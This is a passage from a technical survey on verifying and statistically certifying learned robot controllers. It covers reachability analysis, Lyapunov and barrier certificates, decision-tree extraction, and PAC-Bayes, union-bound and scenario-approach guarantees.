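A verifier can calculate the set of states the robot can reach under the network's commands, called the reachable set, one step at a time. It starts with all permitted starting states, bounds the commands the controller can give in them, and then bounds the states that can follow. It repeats this for every step of the run and checks that no reachable set touches the forbidden region.

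To be sound, each calculated set must contain every state the robot can reach, so it usually contains some unreachable states too. The next step starts from this enlarged set, and the errors accumulate.

Suppose a robot moves along a line according to x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller is u = −0.5x. If the robot starts between −1 and 1, its distance from zero halves at every step. Suppose the verifier analyses the controller and the robot separately. It calculates that the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this range to the range of positions, and gets a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes the impossible case of a robot at 1 receiving a command of 0.5, when the controller would send −0.5. After ten steps, the robot is within 0.001 of zero, but the calculated range extends from −57.7 to 57.7.

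The shape of the set can cause a similar problem, known as wrapping error. Suppose the robot's motion rotates the set of possible states by 45° at every step, and the verifier stores each set as an upright box. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45° is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps, the true set is back in its original position, but the calculated box is 16 times too wide.

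Verifiers can avoid much of this error by writing later states as functions of the starting state. In the first example, they would store x(1) = 0.5x(0) and x(2) = 0.25x(0), which are exact. They can also use more flexible shapes than boxes, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces. All three methods take more computing time.

### What closed-loop verifiers can prove

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the entire run. Its verifier, CLIPPER, builds one calculation that contains a copy of the network and the robot's equations for every time step. It bounds nonlinear terms, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, above and below with linear functions. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it can split the range of a state variable at the start or partway through the run, or split on the sign of a unit's input. To save time,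 it first calculates ordinary boxes step by step and uses formulas that span several steps only where the boxes are inconclusive.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 problems for neural-network controllers from ARCH-COMP 2025, another verification competition. In four of them, sampled runs indicated that the required property is false, so the tools only calculated the reachable sets. The table shows how long each tool took to certify the property in the other eight. CORA was the strongest of the five existing tools in the comparison.

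| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Length of run | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 of 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s | 3.5 s | Not certified |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
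| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Not certified | Not certified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | Not certified | Not certified |

CLIPPER completed 10 of the 12 problems, certifying six of the eight and calculating reachable sets for the other four. CORA completed eight of the 12. An older tool, OVERTVerify, took four and a half hours on the unicycle problem, which CLIPPER solved in 79 seconds on a desktop computer. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping error, since CLIPPER reports its sets as upright boxes and CORA uses shapes with slanted sides, which suit a vehicle that turns.

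The certified networks are small, with 100 to 500 hidden units, but network size does not explain most of the differences in how hard the controllers were to certify. CLIPPER certified the attitude controller in 3.5 seconds but could not certify the quadrotor controller, which has the same number and type of hidden units but twice as many state variables and a longer run. CLIPPER split state ranges in every case and never split on a unit, because most of the error came from the robot's equations. On the unicycle problem, only seven of the 500 units had inputs that could take either sign. Replacing such a network with a simpler one would not have made the proof much easier. The docking problem may be an exception, because the spacecraft's equations are linear and its network is the largest in the set.

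The two navigation problems have the same robot, task and network layout, and differ only in how the network was trained. The robust network learned from deliberately disturbed inputs. CLIPPER certified it eight times as fast as the standard network, and CORA certified it 36 times as fast as the standard network. A designer can therefore make a controller easier to verify by changing how it is trained, without changing the policy family.

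These certificates have two important limits. They apply to a simplified model that jumps from one time step to the next. In the navigation problems, a step lasts 0.2 seconds, and the proof does not cover the robot's position between steps. The certificates also cover at most 20 seconds of motion, which is enough for one manoeuvre but not for a robot that works all day.

### Working backwards from a failure

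A verifier can also start from the failures and work backwards to find every state from which one could occur. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for controllers that receive inaccurate estimates of the robot's state. For each state, the method calculates the smallest safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that the worst disturbances and estimation errors could produce during the rest of the run. If that margin is above zero, the state is safe.

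The family affects how accurate the answer is. Suppose the controller multiplies a distance estimate by a fixed gain, and the estimate may be wrong by up to 10 cm. The worst case is easy to find because the command changes in proportion to the error, so its extremes occur at −10 cm and +10 cm. With a neural network, the worst case could occur at any error in that range. Lin and colleagues therefore use a network verifier to bound the possible commands and assume that the worst command within those bounds could occur, even if the network would never send it. The result is sound but may reject states that are safe.

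They also suggest using the method to choose a controller. The designer calculates the verified margin for several parameter settings and keeps the setting with the largest margin. The designer doesn't need to correct for picking the best of many, because each margin comes from a proof rather than from tests.

### Proofs for runs of any length

To cover a run of unlimited length, the designer can look for a quantity that can only move in a safe direction. For stability, this is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the rest state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

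V(x(t+1)) < V(x(t)) whenever x(t) is not the rest state

A Lyapunov function can show which starting states a controller brings to zero for the unstable robot x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with commands limited to between −1 and 1. Let the controller be u = −0.7x, clipped to those limits, and let V = x². When x is between about −1.43 and 1.43, the clip has no effect and the next state is 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value. When x is above that range, the controller sends −1 and the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. By symmetry, the same argument applies to negative x. V therefore falls at every step for any starting state between −5 and 5 except zero, and the robot settles at zero.

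The proof checks one step from every state in a region instead of calculating whole runs, and its conclusion then holds for any number of steps. The region must consist of all states where V is below some level, here 25. Otherwise the robot could leave the region even while V fell.

To prove that a robot avoids a forbidden region, the designer can use a barrier function. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, require a function B with three properties:

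- B is greater than zero at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or less at every starting state.
- B never increases from one step to the next.

A run that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. (The function h in the earlier projection example had the opposite sign and was positive at safe states.) For instance, suppose a controller brakes at 1 m/s² or harder until the robot stops. Let d be the distance to a fixed obstacle and

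B = v²/2 − d

The first term is the stopping distance at 1 m/s². If the robot reached the obstacle while still moving, d would be zero and B would be positive. While the robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s², both terms shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. Harder braking makes B fall. A robot that starts at 2 m/s and 2.5 m from the obstacle has B = −0.5, so it will not hit the obstacle.

Finding V or B by hand is rarely possible for a neural controller. Many researchers therefore train a second network to serve as the function, in a loop:

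1. A learner adjusts the function, and sometimes the controller too, until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and continues training.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the function is a certificate.

The conditions concern a single step, so a tool for verifying networks can check them if the robot's equations are also written as a network. VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind, one of which concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and disproving 12, while no other tool proved any. Each problem covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. The ring excludes the rest state, near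 which V barely falls and even a slightly loose bound can spoil the proof. A small trained network approximated the quadrotor's physics, so the proofs apply to the real machine only as far as that network is accurate.

The other benchmark contained 12 functions trained to be safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving that six were valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. The verifier's step is necessary because a function trained to be a certificate can fail to be one.

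Verification is also the slow part of the loop. The developers of α,β-CROWN reported in 2025 that a new way of discarding parts of the problem had more than halved the running time of Lyapunov proofs. But Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) write in *Training with Hard Constraints* that some verifiers return false counterexamples, which cause unnecessary rounds of training.

Kong and colleagues build the proof into training, so they do not need a separate verifier. They divide the state space into cells and calculate the worst violation of each certificate condition that could occur in each cell. Training reduces the sum of these violations. If the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold throughout the state space and the proof is complete. The same procedure can train the controller and its certificate together, which steers training towards controllers that the procedure can certify.

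The robots are subject to random disturbances, so the certificate gives a probability. The function V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at every starting state and at least β at every unsafe state. Its expected value must fall with each step taken from any other state outside the goal. The robot then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. To see why, let p be the chance of reaching an unsafe state first. V is at least β when those runs reach the unsafe state and at least zero in the rest, so its average is at least pβ. The average started at 1 or less and cannot have risen, so p is at most 1/β. A function with β = 20 certifies a success rate of at least 95%.

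This method worked for systems with up to five state variables. The limit comes from the number of cells. With 20 divisions per variable, five variables give 3.2 million cells and ten give about 10 trillion. For systems with at least ten variables, Kong and colleagues instead check the conditions at sampled states. This shows, with high confidence, that the conditions hold except in a small part of the state space. The result is much weaker because the robot's runs could still pass through that part.

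### Controllers chosen because they are easy to check

When network verifiers were much weaker, some researchers replaced the trained network with a simpler controller that imitates it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the pole leans more than 2° to the left, and gives a command at the end of each path. A tree with 500 end points divides the states into 500 regions with a simple rule in each, so a verifier has far fewer cases to consider than it might with a network.

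Their method, VIPER, first trains a network. It then runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree visits, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong command would hurt performance more. The trees scored as well as the networks. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as trees from an earlier method without this weighting.

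Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They showed that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies to every later return, so the proof covers games of any length. Their first attempt failed because the verifier found a situation in which the tree would miss the ball, even though it had a perfect score in play. They had to make the paddle slightly longer to complete the proof.

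Their other proofs were more limited. For a cart that balances a pole, they proved that the pole stays up for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. They also certified a region of stability, again using an approximate model. For the original Atari version of Pong, they had no equations for the game, so they could show only that small changes in the state do not change the tree's command.

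Zhu and colleagues used short programs instead of trees. For an inverted pendulum, they chose programs of the form θ₁η + θ₂ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular speed. This family has only two parameters. Their search looked for values that stayed close to a trained network's commands and kept the pendulum out of unsafe states, and it found

u = −12.05η − 5.87ω

They then found a barrier function that proves a pendulum starting within 20° of upright, with its starting speed similarly limited, never falls to 90°. If the proof had failed, they would have used the counterexample to guide the search for another program.

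Such a simple program may control the robot less well than the network. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but not learn to walk efficiently. They therefore let the network keep control and use the program as a backup. Before each command, a monitor predicts the next state. If that state lies outside the region proved safe with the barrier function, the program's command replaces the network's. The proof covers the network and its backup together. This arrangement added only a few percent to the computing time, but the prediction still depends on an accurate model of the robot.

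Network verifiers have since removed part of the reason for these substitutions. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues described verifying neural controllers as very inefficient, if feasible at all. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that the best verifiers could not handle a neural controller over unlimited time with complicated physics. Tools in 2026 can do this for some systems with up to six state variables. VNN-COMP also includes 32 problems on two-level lattice networks, whose structure allows fast specialised verification. Several general-purpose verifiers now solve all 32, although each network has only two inputs.

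Trees and short programs are still useful where a person has to read the controller or a cheap processor has to run it. They are much less suitable for controllers that work from images. Even for Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions of the objects instead of the pixels. On a robot with a camera, another network would have to estimate those positions, and a proof about the tree would also need a bound on that network's errors.

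## Statistical guarantees for a controller selected from a family

Most proofs about a controller require equations for the robot and its surroundings. Nobody can write these for every room a delivery robot may enter. But a designer can often simulate the robot in a sample of rooms, test many candidate controllers there, and keep the one with the best record. That record tends to overstate how good the controller is, because the best of many records is partly luck. In the earlier example, 50 controllers each failed 5% of the time, and there was a 26% chance that at least one of them would complete 100 runs without failing.

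The designer can correct for selection bias without new runs by calculating how well the luckiest candidate could have done. This calculation depends on the number of candidates, so the designer has to fix the family before seeing the results.

### The union bound

Suppose the family contains L controllers and the designer runs all of them in the same N sampled environments. We call a controller bad if its true failure rate is above ε.

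1. Any one bad controller has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ᴺ of completing its N runs without a failure.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound. Since there are at most L bad controllers, the chance that any of them has a clean record is at most L(1 − ε)ᴺ.
3. The designer chooses ε so that L(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every controller with a clean record then fails at a rate of at most ε.

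As with the fresh test, it follows that

ε ≤ ln(L/δ)/N

For 50 candidates and 1,000 runs at 99% confidence, the bound is ln(5,000)/1,000, or 0.85%. A fresh test of a single controller would give 0.46%, so choosing among 50 less than doubles the bound. Step 2 does not require the controllers' results to be independent, which matters because they all ran in the same environments and one difficult room may cause many of them to fail.

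The bound covers every controller that had no failures in testing, so the designer can choose among those for another reason, such as speed. If every controller failed at least once, the designer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ/L in place of δ. If a controller chosen from a family of 50 failed five times in 1,000 runs, this bound on its failure probability is about 1.85%, compared with 1.3% for a controller with the same record tested alone.

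Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, apply the union bound to controllers whose parameters the designer has restricted to a grid. They show that the following number of runs is enough if the chosen controller may fail up to m times:

N ≥ (1/ε)(m + ln(L/δ) + √(2m ln(L/δ)))

A grid with 20 values for each of ten gains contains about ten trillion controllers. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the designer needs 3,457 runs without a failure, compared with 461 for a single controller. Training only has to find one controller that succeeds in all 3,457 environments, so it does not have to try all ten trillion.

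### Repeated rounds of training and testing

Many designers train a controller further if it fails its test, then test the new version. Each round gives them another chance to pass by luck. They don't know in advance how many rounds they will need, so they have no value for L.

Alamo and colleagues solve this by giving each round a smaller share of δ than the one before. In one version, round k gets a share of 6/(π²k²), so the shares never add up to more than 1, however many rounds there are. With ε and δ both at 1%, a controller needs about 510 clean runs to pass in the first round, 970 in the tenth and 1,430 in the hundredth. Every round must use new environments.

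A rule that allows no failures can prevent the procedure from ever finishing. In an example by Alamo and colleagues, the best possible design breaks its specification 7.4% of the time and the limit is 10%, so an acceptable design exists. But the tests get longer, and a design that fails 7.4% of the time will rarely get through a long one without failing. The chance that the procedure accepts nothing in a million rounds is over 98%. Alamo and colleagues therefore let the permitted number of failures grow with the length of the test, and they prove that this version eventually accepts a design, provided the search keeps producing good enough candidates with at least some minimum probability.

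### PAC-Bayes control

The union bound, in this form, treats all candidates alike and counts only failures. PAC-Bayes theory, which machine-learning researchers developed in the 1990s, lets a designer favour controllers expected to work better and bound an average cost that reflects partial success. Anirudha Majumdar and Max Goldstein applied it to robot controllers in 2018, and Majumdar and colleagues published the extended version in 2020. To their knowledge, this work was the first attempt to guarantee the performance of learned controllers in new environments for robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensors such as depth cameras.

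The method is based on an analogy with image classification, where each data point is a picture and the classifier incurs a loss on each one. For a robot, each data point is a whole environment, and the loss is the cost of a rollout there. A theorem that bounds the average loss on new pictures then also bounds the average cost in new environments.

The designer begins by choosing a prior, which gives every controller in the family a probability. After seeing how the controllers perform in N environments, the designer chooses a second distribution, called the posterior, which may depend on the results in any way. The robot draws its controller at random from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N environments,

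C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

- P₀ is the prior and P the posterior.
- C(P) is the average cost in new environments, when the robot draws its controller from P. Each cost lies between 0 and 1.
- Ĉ(P) is the corresponding average over the N training environments.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite list it is the sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/P₀(i)) over all controllers i.

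If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero. If the prior is uniform over 50 controllers and the posterior puts all its probability on one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. If the prior had already given that controller a probability of one half, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.7. The bound is therefore tighter when the prior favours the controller that training selects, but it is valid even when the prior favours others. A controller with a prior probability of zero would make the divergence infinite if selected, so the prior must give every controller that training might select a nonzero probability.

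Majumdar and colleagues choose the posterior by minimizing the whole bound, not just the training cost. A controller with a slightly lower training cost therefore gets more probability only if the improvement outweighs the added divergence from the prior.

The square root makes the formula loose when costs are low. Majumdar and colleagues therefore use it only to choose the posterior and calculate the final bound from a tighter version. It is the largest q for which

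Ĉ ln(Ĉ/q) + (1 − Ĉ) ln((1 − Ĉ)/(1 − q)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

Suppose one of 50 controllers completes 1,000 runs without a failure and the posterior puts all its probability on that controller. At 99% confidence, the simple PAC-Bayes formula gives a failure rate of at most 8.0%, and the tighter one gives at most 1.26%. The union bound gives at most 0.85% from the same data, so PAC-Bayes has no advantage in this simplest case.

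### Fifty obstacle-avoidance rules

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drives at a fixed 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance along 20 rays, which fan out to 60° on either side and reach up to 5 m. The controller computes a turning command

u = K₁/y₁ + K₂/y₂ + … + K₂₀/y₂₀

where yᵢ is the distance along ray i and Kᵢ is a weight. Close obstacles count for more because the rule divides by distance. For a ray at an angle θ to the right, the weight is

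K = b(1 − θ/a)

and a ray at the same angle to the left has the opposite weight. The number b sets how strongly the robot reacts, and a sets how the reaction changes towards the sides. With a = 2.5 radians, an obstacle 1 m away on the right outweighs one 4 m away at the same angle on the left, so the robot turns left. Five values of a and ten of b give 50 controllers.

Each run lasted five seconds and had a cost of 1 if the robot hit anything and 0 otherwise. The prior was uniform over the 50 rules, and δ was 1%. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true cost of each posterior from 100,000 further environments.

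| Training environments | Bound on average cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The bound is about twice the true cost with 100 environments and within 0.013 of it with 10,000. The additional data hardly improved the controllers and mostly reduced the bound's margin for sampling error.

That allowance was necessary because the training cost with 100 environments was well below the true cost. Under the tighter formula, a bound of 0.178 is possible only if the training cost was below 0.05, yet the same posterior collided in 8.7% of new environments. The gap came partly from selection and partly from chance. With 10,000 environments, the formula implies a training cost of at most about 0.083, which matches the true cost.

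PAC-Bayes also made good use of only 100 environments. If the designer had chosen a rule using 50 of them and tested it on the other 50, four failures would have given a bound of 21.5%. However, the simulator could have supplied many more environments. Each run took about 0.01 seconds, so 100,000 test runs would have taken less than 20 minutes and given a bound of about 9%. The method is more useful when environments are hard to obtain, for instance when someone has to build each one.

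Under all 50 rules, every turning command in this experiment stayed within its limits, which allowed each wheel's speed to differ from the average by at most half. The robot still hit something in 8–9% of environments, and only the statistical bound guaranteed a limit on how often it collided. The robot could not brake, and at its fixed speed the sharpest permitted turn had a radius of half a metre, so some gaps were too tight for any permitted command.

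### The drone

Majumdar and colleagues ran a hardware test with the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and flies forward like a plane. They measured how it responded to commands, built a simulation from the results, and tried 100 rules of the same form in 1,000 simulated environments. The resulting posterior had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% at 99% confidence. To succeed, the drone had to fly for five seconds at 2 m/s without touching a cylinder or the surrounding net, and then land safely.

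The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in obstacle courses not used in training. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it. Taken alone, two failures in 20 trials show at 99% confidence only that the success rate is at least 64%. The guarantee applies to simulated courses and carries over to real ones only if the simulation is accurate. Sensing was also easier than it would be outdoors. The drone has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured.

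### From a random mixture to one controller

The PAC-Bayes formula bounds an average over controllers as well as environments, so a posterior with an average failure rate of 10% might give 90% of its probability to a flawless controller and 10% to one that always crashes. Majumdar and colleagues say that a fixed controller may be preferable where safety is critical. They also consider their priors simplistic and suggest building physical knowledge into them or learning them from human experts.

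Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a bound for a single controller θ. The designer draws θ from the posterior once and then keeps it. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw,

C(θ) ≤ Ĉ(θ) + [ln(P(θ)/P₀(θ)) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λM²/8N

M is the largest possible cost, and λ is a positive number the designer fixes beforehand. The ratio between the controller's posterior and prior probabilities replaces the divergence. For one controller chosen with certainty from 50 that are equally likely under the prior, with 1,000 environments and costs up to 1, the best λ is about 261. At 99% confidence, the bound is then 0.065 above the training cost, slightly less than the 0.080 given by the simple formula for mixtures.

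Boroujeni and colleagues also combine this bound with a guarantee of stability by construction. Their priors and posteriors cover only the stabilizing neural controllers that Galimberti and colleagues developed, so any controller drawn from them is certain to be stable. Its average cost is below the bound with confidence 1 − δ. The stability proof requires a known model of the robot and disturbances that die out over time. The cost bound requires a maximum cost, which many control problems lack. Boroujeni and colleagues create one by replacing each cost c with M tanh(c/γ), where γ is a constant. This function is nearly proportional to c when c is small and levels off at M. Costs of 3γ and 30γ become nearly equal, so the bound no longer limits how bad the worst runs are.

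*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) gives a bound for linear robots that doesn't need a maximum cost, only that very high costs be rare, in a precise sense. The bound's margin is proportional to how much the controller's cost varies, so a controller with steady performance gets a tighter certificate than an erratic one. The bound also allows for new environments that differ from the training ones, as Majumdar and colleagues had done by a different method.

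PAC-Bayes theory also assumes that data points are independent. Separate environments can satisfy this assumption, but within a single run each state depends on the last. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that accounts for this dependence through the mixing time, which is roughly how long earlier states continue to affect later ones. The bound gives meaningful certificates for controllers trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's own training method also uses the bound to guide exploration. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists now use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify controllers and to train them, by minimizing the bound.

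### The scenario approach

Control engineers often write a specification as a constraint that should hold in every condition, for example that a motor never reaches its torque limit whatever the wind does. There are infinitely many winds, so a computer cannot check them all. In the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005, the designer draws N conditions at random. The designer then finds the parameters that perform best while satisfying the constraint in all N of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of conditions:

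N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of parameters, and β has the same role as δ. With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen parameters violate the constraint in at most a fraction ε of all conditions.

The theorem requires the problem to be convex. If two parameter settings satisfy the constraint under a given condition, every setting on the straight line between them must also satisfy it, and the cost function must be bowl-shaped.

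A problem with one parameter shows why the theorem works. Suppose a designer wants the shortest following distance that would have been enough in N sampled emergency stops. This is the longest of the N stopping distances. A new stop violates the constraint only if it is longer than all of them, which has probability 1/(N + 1) because each of the N + 1 stops is equally likely to be the longest. In a convex problem with d parameters, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. By the same reasoning, the average violation rate is at most d/(N + 1).

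The exact theorem limits the chance that the violation rate exceeds ε to

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is also the chance of seeing at most d − 1 failures in N runs of a controller that fails at rate ε. The designer therefore gets the same bound as from a fresh test with d − 1 failures, although the same N conditions determined the parameters.

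Campi and colleagues apply the method to a compensator that measures a disturbance and tries to cancel its effect. The compensator has two gains, and the system it acts on has four coefficients that the designer knows only roughly. The designer wants the smallest guaranteed limit on the variance of the output, and this limit counts as a third parameter. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula requires 5,206 sampled systems. The resulting gains keep the variance below 1.16 in at least 99% of possible systems. Gains designed for the most likely system worked better on that system but let the variance exceed 1.16 on some others.

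At β = 1%, the same problem would need only 1,522 samples. The formula also overestimates how many samples are needed. Alamo and colleagues proved a version that reduces 5,206 to about 3,960, and the exact theorem requires about 2,900.

### Restricting the family to make the problem convex

Many robot problems are not convex. A robot may be able to avoid a cylinder by steering left or right, but averaging those two rules sends the robot straight into the cylinder. The theorem therefore would not apply to the 50 steering rules even if the designer let a and b vary continuously.

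For linear robots, the designer can choose a family that makes the problem convex. Campi and colleagues, for example, use a form of the Youla parameterization, in which every choice of a stable system Q gives a stabilizing controller. In their version, Q outputs a weighted sum of present and past signals. The robot's motion and commands are then linear in the weights, so limits on either become convex constraints. The designer can search for the weights that best suppress sampled disturbances while keeping every command within the motor's limits. This parameterization guarantees stability and also makes it possible to bound saturation statistically.

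Kong and colleagues use a similar approach for neural certificates they check at sampled states. They first train the controller and its certificate by any convenient method, then optimize only some of the parameters with a scenario linear program, which is convex even though training the whole network is not.

Designers can also solve scenario problems while the system is running. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026), the controller plans a few steps ahead, compares each prediction with what happens, and stores the errors. At every step, it searches for a plan that stays within the system's limits for many randomly drawn combinations of stored errors. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a pair of water tanks, this considerably reduced violations of those limits. The guarantee depends on future errors resembling the stored ones,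 which is less certain after a sudden change.

The scenario approach can also certify a finished controller. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, train a controller in one set of environments and measure its performance in another. With the controller fixed, the only remaining parameter is the guaranteed performance level. In one of their examples, a drone flying in unknown wind can reach its target by a short route among obstacles or by a safer detour.

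In such a test, the designer can promise a higher success rate by discarding the worst environments, but this raises the risk that the controller will do worse than promised in a new environment. Suppose the designer knew the controller's exact success rate in each of 300 test environments. At 99% confidence, the probability that its success rate in a new environment would be below the lowest of these rates is at most 1.5%. If the designer had planned beforehand to ignore the five worst environments, the promised success rate would be higher, but the upper limit on the risk would rise to 4.3%. Schnitzer and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimated success rates, as in their 2026 method.

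### Counting the examples that determine the controller

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended scenario theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that do not involve optimization. The toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) traces this development and notes that newer results give bounds tailored to each problem. The designer can count the examples that determine the solution after finding it, instead of assuming in advance that there are d of them.

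Ordinary neural-network training makes this difficult because every example may affect the result slightly. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoid the problem by controlling which examples training sees:

1. Start with a controller chosen without the data and an empty training set.
2. Run the controller in all the environments outside the training set.
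3. If it succeeds in all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the environment with the worst failure into the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.

The certificate depends on the number of environments in the final training set. If ten out of 1,000 were enough, the final controller's failure rate is at most 2.5%, with 99% confidence. The reasoning is similar to that for the longest emergency stop, because ten environments determined the controller and it then passed the other 990. The formula accounts for the procedure having picked those ten after seeing the results.

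This guarantee does not depend on the size of the policy family or on convexity. The designer must fix the training algorithm, the starting controller and the rule for ranking failures, but the algorithm can train a network of any size. This weakens the statistical case for restricting the family. A small family may still help indirectly if it needs fewer examples to determine a good controller. Retraining after each added environment can be slow, although Paccagnan and colleagues suggest continuing from the previous network and adding several environments at a time.

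### What the methods assume and deliver

The table shows what each method would certify from 1,000 sampled environments at 99% confidence if the selected controller had no failures. For Pick-to-Learn, this means no failures outside the training set.

| Method | What the designer fixes beforehand | What the certificate covers | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | A list of 50 controllers | Every controller with a clean record | 0.85% |
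| PAC-Bayes | A prior, here equal over 50 controllers | A random mixture, here with all its probability on one controller | 1.26% |
| Scenario approach | A convex problem, here with 3 parameters | The best solution for the sampled conditions | 0.84% |
| Pick-to-Learn | A training algorithm and a ranking of failures | The final controller, here determined by 10 environments | 2.5% |

The percentages show how large each correction is, but they do not rank the methods, because each method suits different problems. The union bound is simplest for a short list of controllers. PAC-Bayes is better when the designer has a well-founded prior or wants to bound an average cost. Its certificate holds for every posterior the designer considers. The scenario approach gives a tight bound for a problem with few parameters, but only if the problem is convex. Pick-to-Learn is the most widely applicable but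 usually needs the most computation.

All four assume that the sampled environments are independent and come from the same source as future ones, and all leave a small share of environments in which the controller may fail. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such statistical guarantees from those based on Lipschitz bounds. If a safety margin is 10 cm at a sampled state and can change by at most 2 cm for each centimetre of movement, it is positive at every state less than 5 cm away. Enough samples can cover the whole region this way, without exceptions. However, the designer must know a valid Lipschitz bound, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

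## What happens to the guarantees as the family grows

A designer whose controllers perform poorly will usually want a larger family, with more candidates, more parameters or a pretrained model inside it. Some guarantees still hold in the larger family. Clipping limits the motor torque whatever the size of the network, and a recurrent equilibrium network is guaranteed to be contracting whether it has 118,000 parameters or a single internal state. These guarantees come from the form of the controller, so the designer loses them only by adding controllers of a different form.

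A proof about one trained controller does not depend on the rest of the family, but larger controllers usually take longer to verify. Methods that divide the states into cells become slower still if they also choose the commands, because the work then grows exponentially with the number of commands too, as Samari and colleagues note. Two commands with 20 divisions each multiply the work by 400. Searching for a barrier function avoids the grid, but if the search fails, the designer doesn't know whether the controller is unsafe or the search was too weak.

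For statistical bounds, the cost of growth depends on how the family grows.

### Lists and bits

Adding candidates to a finite list loosens the guarantee only slightly, because the union bound ln(L/δ)/N grows with the logarithm of the list's length L. With N = 1,000 clean runs and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), each tenfold increase in L adds 0.23 percentage points to the bound.

Neural networks also form a finite list, since a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. If the parameters take up b bits, there are 2ᵇ possible controllers, and the bound becomes

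ε ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N

The table applies this to three lists, to the drone network with 2,084 parameters, and to a vision-language-action model with 5 billion. It assumes 32 bits per parameter for the drone network and 16 for the larger model.

| Family | Bound after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 controllers | 0.85% | 852 |
| A million controllers | 1.84% | 1,843 |
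| A trillion controllers | 3.22% | 3,224 |
| All settings of the drone network | Vacuous | 4.6 million |
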